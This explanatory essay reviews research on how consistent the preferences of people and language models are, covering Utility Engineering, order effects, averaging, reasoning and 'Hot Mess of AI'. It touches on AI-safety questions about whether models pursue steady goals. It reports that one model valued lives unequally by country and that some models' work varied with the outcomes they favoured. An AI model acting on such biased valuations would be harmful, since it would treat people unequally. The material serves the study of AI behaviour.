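The longest follow-up comes from a programme in Malawi, where researchers randomly chose some secondary-school girls to receive a year's tuition and a monthly cash payment. The sample was 2,812 girls from 83 classrooms in 33 public schools, according to *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

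Kim and colleagues reported the results in *Science* in 2018. The programme reduced absence and dropout and raised exam scores. Four years after the programme, the researchers gave the young women budgets to divide in experiments on risk and on payments at different dates. Those who had been offered the programme made choices that came closer to maximizing some utility function. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for changes in cognitive and other skills.

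Nobody had trained the girls on these tasks, so this is good evidence that an improvement in consistency can carry over to new choices and last for years. It is weaker evidence that lessons caused the improvement, because the programme provided money as well as schooling, and the girls then led somewhat different lives for four years. The test also measures only consistency, not whether the women got more of what they wanted.

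Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tried to remove particular errors of judgement in a single session. One of these was confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Some participants played a video game that gave them feedback on their own errors, and others watched an instructional video. The game reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and by at least 24 per cent two to three months later. The video reduced it by about 19 per cent at both points.

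A later experiment by the same group tested whether the training carried over to a different task. In it, 290 students analysed a business case without knowing that it was connected with their training. Trained students were 29 per cent less likely to choose an inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis. This is useful evidence that training against one bias can carry over to a new task, but an agent could improve one habit of reasoning and still have circular preferences.

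Falk Lieder's group has studied how people learn to plan. In their experiments, a player chooses a route across a map with hidden rewards, and can pay a small fee to reveal each one before setting off. The researchers can therefore see each step of the player's planning. Players learn from experience which places are worth inspecting and when to stop, but they learn slowly.

In 2022, Frederick Callaway, Lieder and colleagues described a computer tutor for this game. It calculates the best planning strategy after counting the fees, as resource rationality requires, and gives players feedback on how they plan. People who practised with the tutor improved more than those who practised without it. The benefit carried over to a harder version of the game and persisted in a later test. The harder version was still a similar game, so the result may not extend to planning a career or a budget. But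 a precise account of rationality directly helped real agents here, because the researchers had to work out the best strategy for a limited agent before the tutor could teach it.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

A language model is a program trained to predict text, and companies train most models further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Early tests of models' consistency used the same methods as tests on consumers. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods, in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which reviews this work, the model's average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

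These were fairly easy tests, with two goods and few budgets. People often fail longer ones. *GARP-EFM* (2026) uses data on 154 consumers who each chose from 50 budgets, and only 20 were perfectly consistent. A model's score can also fall because of a trivial change to the prompt. *Revealed Rationality* cites a finding that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert makes its choices substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

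Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They described 500 outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and showed pairs of them to 23 models, which had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome.

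They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. In their model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the agent should choose the first 84 per cent of the time. The more accurately such a model predicts the choices, the more coherent the preferences are by this measure.

Larger models did better on several tests:

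- Their choices formed fewer circles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes did so, compared with 25 per cent for an agent that chose at random.
- The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately.
- The utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.
- In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time.

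This is much more consistent than random choice, but still far from perfect. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, so a rate just under 1 per cent would leave some 200,000 circles.

Another result from Mazeika and colleagues complicates the claim that larger models are more coherent. In larger models, the value of delayed money more closely followed a hyperbolic curve, like the one that led the agent in the earlier example to plan to wait for 110 and then take 100. They interpret this as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the future. But a model that applied the same curve afresh each day would reverse some of its earlier plans, even if its preferences at any one time contained almost no circles.

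### Wording, order and forced answers

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't answer "no preference". Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option was listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000 it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000 it always took the car. They conclude that answering "A" in both orders expresses indifference, and they count it as a probability of one half for each option. This also made the fitted utilities more accurate.

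They also varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placed some questions in the middle of long software tasks. For GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. This is good evidence that the answers are not meaningless, though close choices can still flip when the overall ranking barely changes.

The lack of a neutral answer matters more for some conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives in different countries with and without a neutral option. GPT-4o valued the lives equally when it could be neutral, but ranked the countries when it could not. Neither format is obviously right. A model might have learned to give the neutral answer because people approve of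 it, or it might have no view and rank the countries only because it has to choose.

Models' numerical answers can also be inconsistent. If a model estimates that a person would pay 30 for one item and 20 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay 10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models such questions and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. These are judgements about someone else's preferences, but an assistant that shops for a user would rely on them.

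*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between having coherent economic preferences and ignoring features that should not matter, such as wording. In its tests of investment choices, every model preferred more money to less, and transitivity was high. The models behaved like textbook agents in these ways, but this doesn't show that they would give the same answer if a question were worded differently.

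### What averaging can hide

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, and found that changing the order of the options could have a large effect on the answers. The violations came from seven categories, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each model completed 12 sets of comparisons, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. The models answered without reasoning first.

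In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers fitted a single ranking of the seven categories. An agent that chose at random would fit one about once in 400 attempts, so the answers had a good deal of structure. But the model followed its ranking at least 90 per cent of the time for every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Even a swap between two neighbouring categories counted as a change, but some changes were much larger. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation with the options in one order and as the second least bad with the order reversed.

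Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets. Four of the five models now had a consistent ranking, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

An average can be consistent even if nothing that went into it was. Suppose a model compares options A, B and C in two settings, with the following probabilities:

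| Choice | First setting | Second setting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| C over A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

In the first setting, the model usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the second, all three preferences are reversed. Averaging across the two settings gives the ranking A, B, C, but the model doesn't follow that ranking in either one.

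This weakens the conclusion we can draw from *Utility Engineering*, which also averages answers across both orders of the options. If order effects only reflect indifference, averaging just removes noise. But if a model really makes different choices in different settings, its average preferences may be more coherent than its behaviour in any one conversation.

Averaging an agent's answers can also produce circular preferences. If an agent ranks the three flats by rent, size or commute, and picks the criterion at random each time it answers, its combined answers will show the same circular preferences as the flat-hunter's, just as a majority vote would.

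In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that something like this happens in language models. They asked seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks, on city populations and how fast isotopes decay, had correct answers. In the other two, the models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

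Chawla and colleagues found that a single ranking with random noise could not explain the inconsistencies, even when they held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new answers better than a single one.

The extra rankings need not represent competing values. It took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which have only one correct ranking, so some of the variety probably comes from ignorance. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found essentially one ranking, although the noise test had rejected a single ranking there too. Something other than multiple rankings must explain the inconsistency in those cases.

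### Size, training and reasoning

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim that larger models are more coherent. If a model prefers a new park to a new museum, and a better park to that park, it should prefer the better park to the museum. Otherwise its preferences form a circle.

Researchers took 100 statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They then had models compare all seven versions with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version over the other statements at least as often as it chooses a worse one. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. But when they compared the versions with other statements, only about 60 per cent of the seven-version sequences met this standard throughout.

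The table shows results for models tested with and without reasoning (writing out their thinking before answering). "Never dips" is the percentage of sequences in which no better version did worse. "Clear trend" is the percentage in which a statistical test found that choices followed the order of the versions.

| Model | Never dips, no reasoning | Never dips, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
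|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they have not tested this.

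Reasoning raised the "never dips" score in five of the six models, but the "clear trend" score fell in all six. A flat sequence never dips, so a model that always chose the other statement, however good the new version was, would get a perfect "never dips" score. Claude Opus 4.6 had unusually flat sequences, with the highest "never dips" score and the lowest "clear trend" score. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from models making the same choice throughout rather than judging more precisely how good each version is.

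Reasoning also helped least where the models were least consistent. It raised GPT-5.4's "never dips" score from 56 to 90 per cent on life and species, but only from 7 to 10 per cent on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from, which more reasoning would not settle.

Training after the initial text-prediction stage may matter more than size. The base version of GLM-4.5, which lacks this later training, scored 10.1 per cent, while the trained version scored 79.5 per cent without reasoning. But the researchers read the base version's preferences from its internal probabilities, which can show tiny dips that a plain "A" or "B" answer would not. The base version's sequences were about as close to a steady trend as the trained version's, so the gap probably overstates the effect of training.

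Training can also change the preferences themselves. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 choices made by simulated American citizens, and report that this reduced its political bias, even on new questions. The researchers chose the citizens as the target, so the model's closer agreement with them does not mean it resolved its earlier preferences correctly.

### The share of error that is random

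Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something different. They give a model the same task many times and divide its average error into two parts. Bias is the part that comes from making the same mistake every time, and variance is the part that comes from behaving differently on different attempts. Their measure of incoherence is

```
variance / (bias² + variance)
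```

Suppose three agents repeatedly attempt ten tasks, and each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first agent always fails the same two tasks. The second has an 80 per cent chance of success at every task, and the third has a 95 per cent chance.

| Agent | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
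| Succeeds 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Succeeds 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |

The third agent does better than the second on every task and varies less, but it counts as more incoherent because its few remaining errors are almost entirely random.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even among attempts at the same task, so the fact that harder tasks take longer can't fully explain it. Longer and shorter attempts at the same task had similar success rates.

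This does not mean that making a model reason for longer makes it less coherent, since a model's reasoning may run long because it is already confused. When the researchers allowed more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, which fits Ajayi and colleagues' finding that turning reasoning on usually helped.

The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

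Random errors are easier to correct than systematic ones. If the second agent in the table averaged four independent attempts, its variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.04 and its incoherence from 80 to 50 per cent. The researchers confirmed this effect with o4-mini. But an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* therefore need not conflict. Mazeika and colleagues averaged repeated choices and checked whether the averages fitted a ranking of outcomes. Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error came from differences between its attempts at the same task. A model could have perfectly consistent preferences and still make mostly random errors if, for example, it always preferred working software to broken software but introduced a different bug each time it wrote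 code.

For the same reason, a high share of random error is limited evidence that a model lacks a stable goal. A chess player who blunders unpredictably may still want to win every game. Hägele and colleagues argue that future failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for tasks with known correct answers, but the researchers could not measure bias in the open-ended safety questions, which had no correct answer to compare with.

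### Task scores, consistent choices and steady goals

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models to see whether a model that ranks outcomes consistently also works harder for those it ranks highly. They used the method from *Utility Engineering* to find each model's preferences about countries, religions, animal species and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices, so the models were highly consistent by this standard.

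The models then wrote essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Zhou and Ackerman compared work written for an outcome the model ranked highly with work written for one it ranked low. Three other language models judged the quality of the work without seeing the promise.

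The judges preferred the work written for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because adding a strong request for effort produced work that won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. They did take some account of consequences, since their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no sponsor when the promised outcome was harmful.

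A model might not have believed that anyone would fund the outcome, so this doesn't prove that its preferences never influence its actions. But it does separate three findings that are easily confused:

- Higher task scores mean that a model gets more right answers or produces better work. A model can achieve this by learning facts or methods, without any change in its preferences.
- More consistent choices mean that its answers fit together better, as in *Utility Engineering*. A consistent ranking may still have no effect on how hard the model works.
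- Steadier pursuit of one goal means that a model keeps acting to bring about the same outcome across different tasks and over time. Neither a high score nor a consistent ranking establishes this.

The convergent rationality thesis predicts that greater capability will lead to the second, and warnings about powerful maximisers also depend on the third. To test for the third, researchers would need to give a model real opportunities to advance the same outcome in many unrelated tasks, and see whether it kept taking them without being asked, even when the wording changed.
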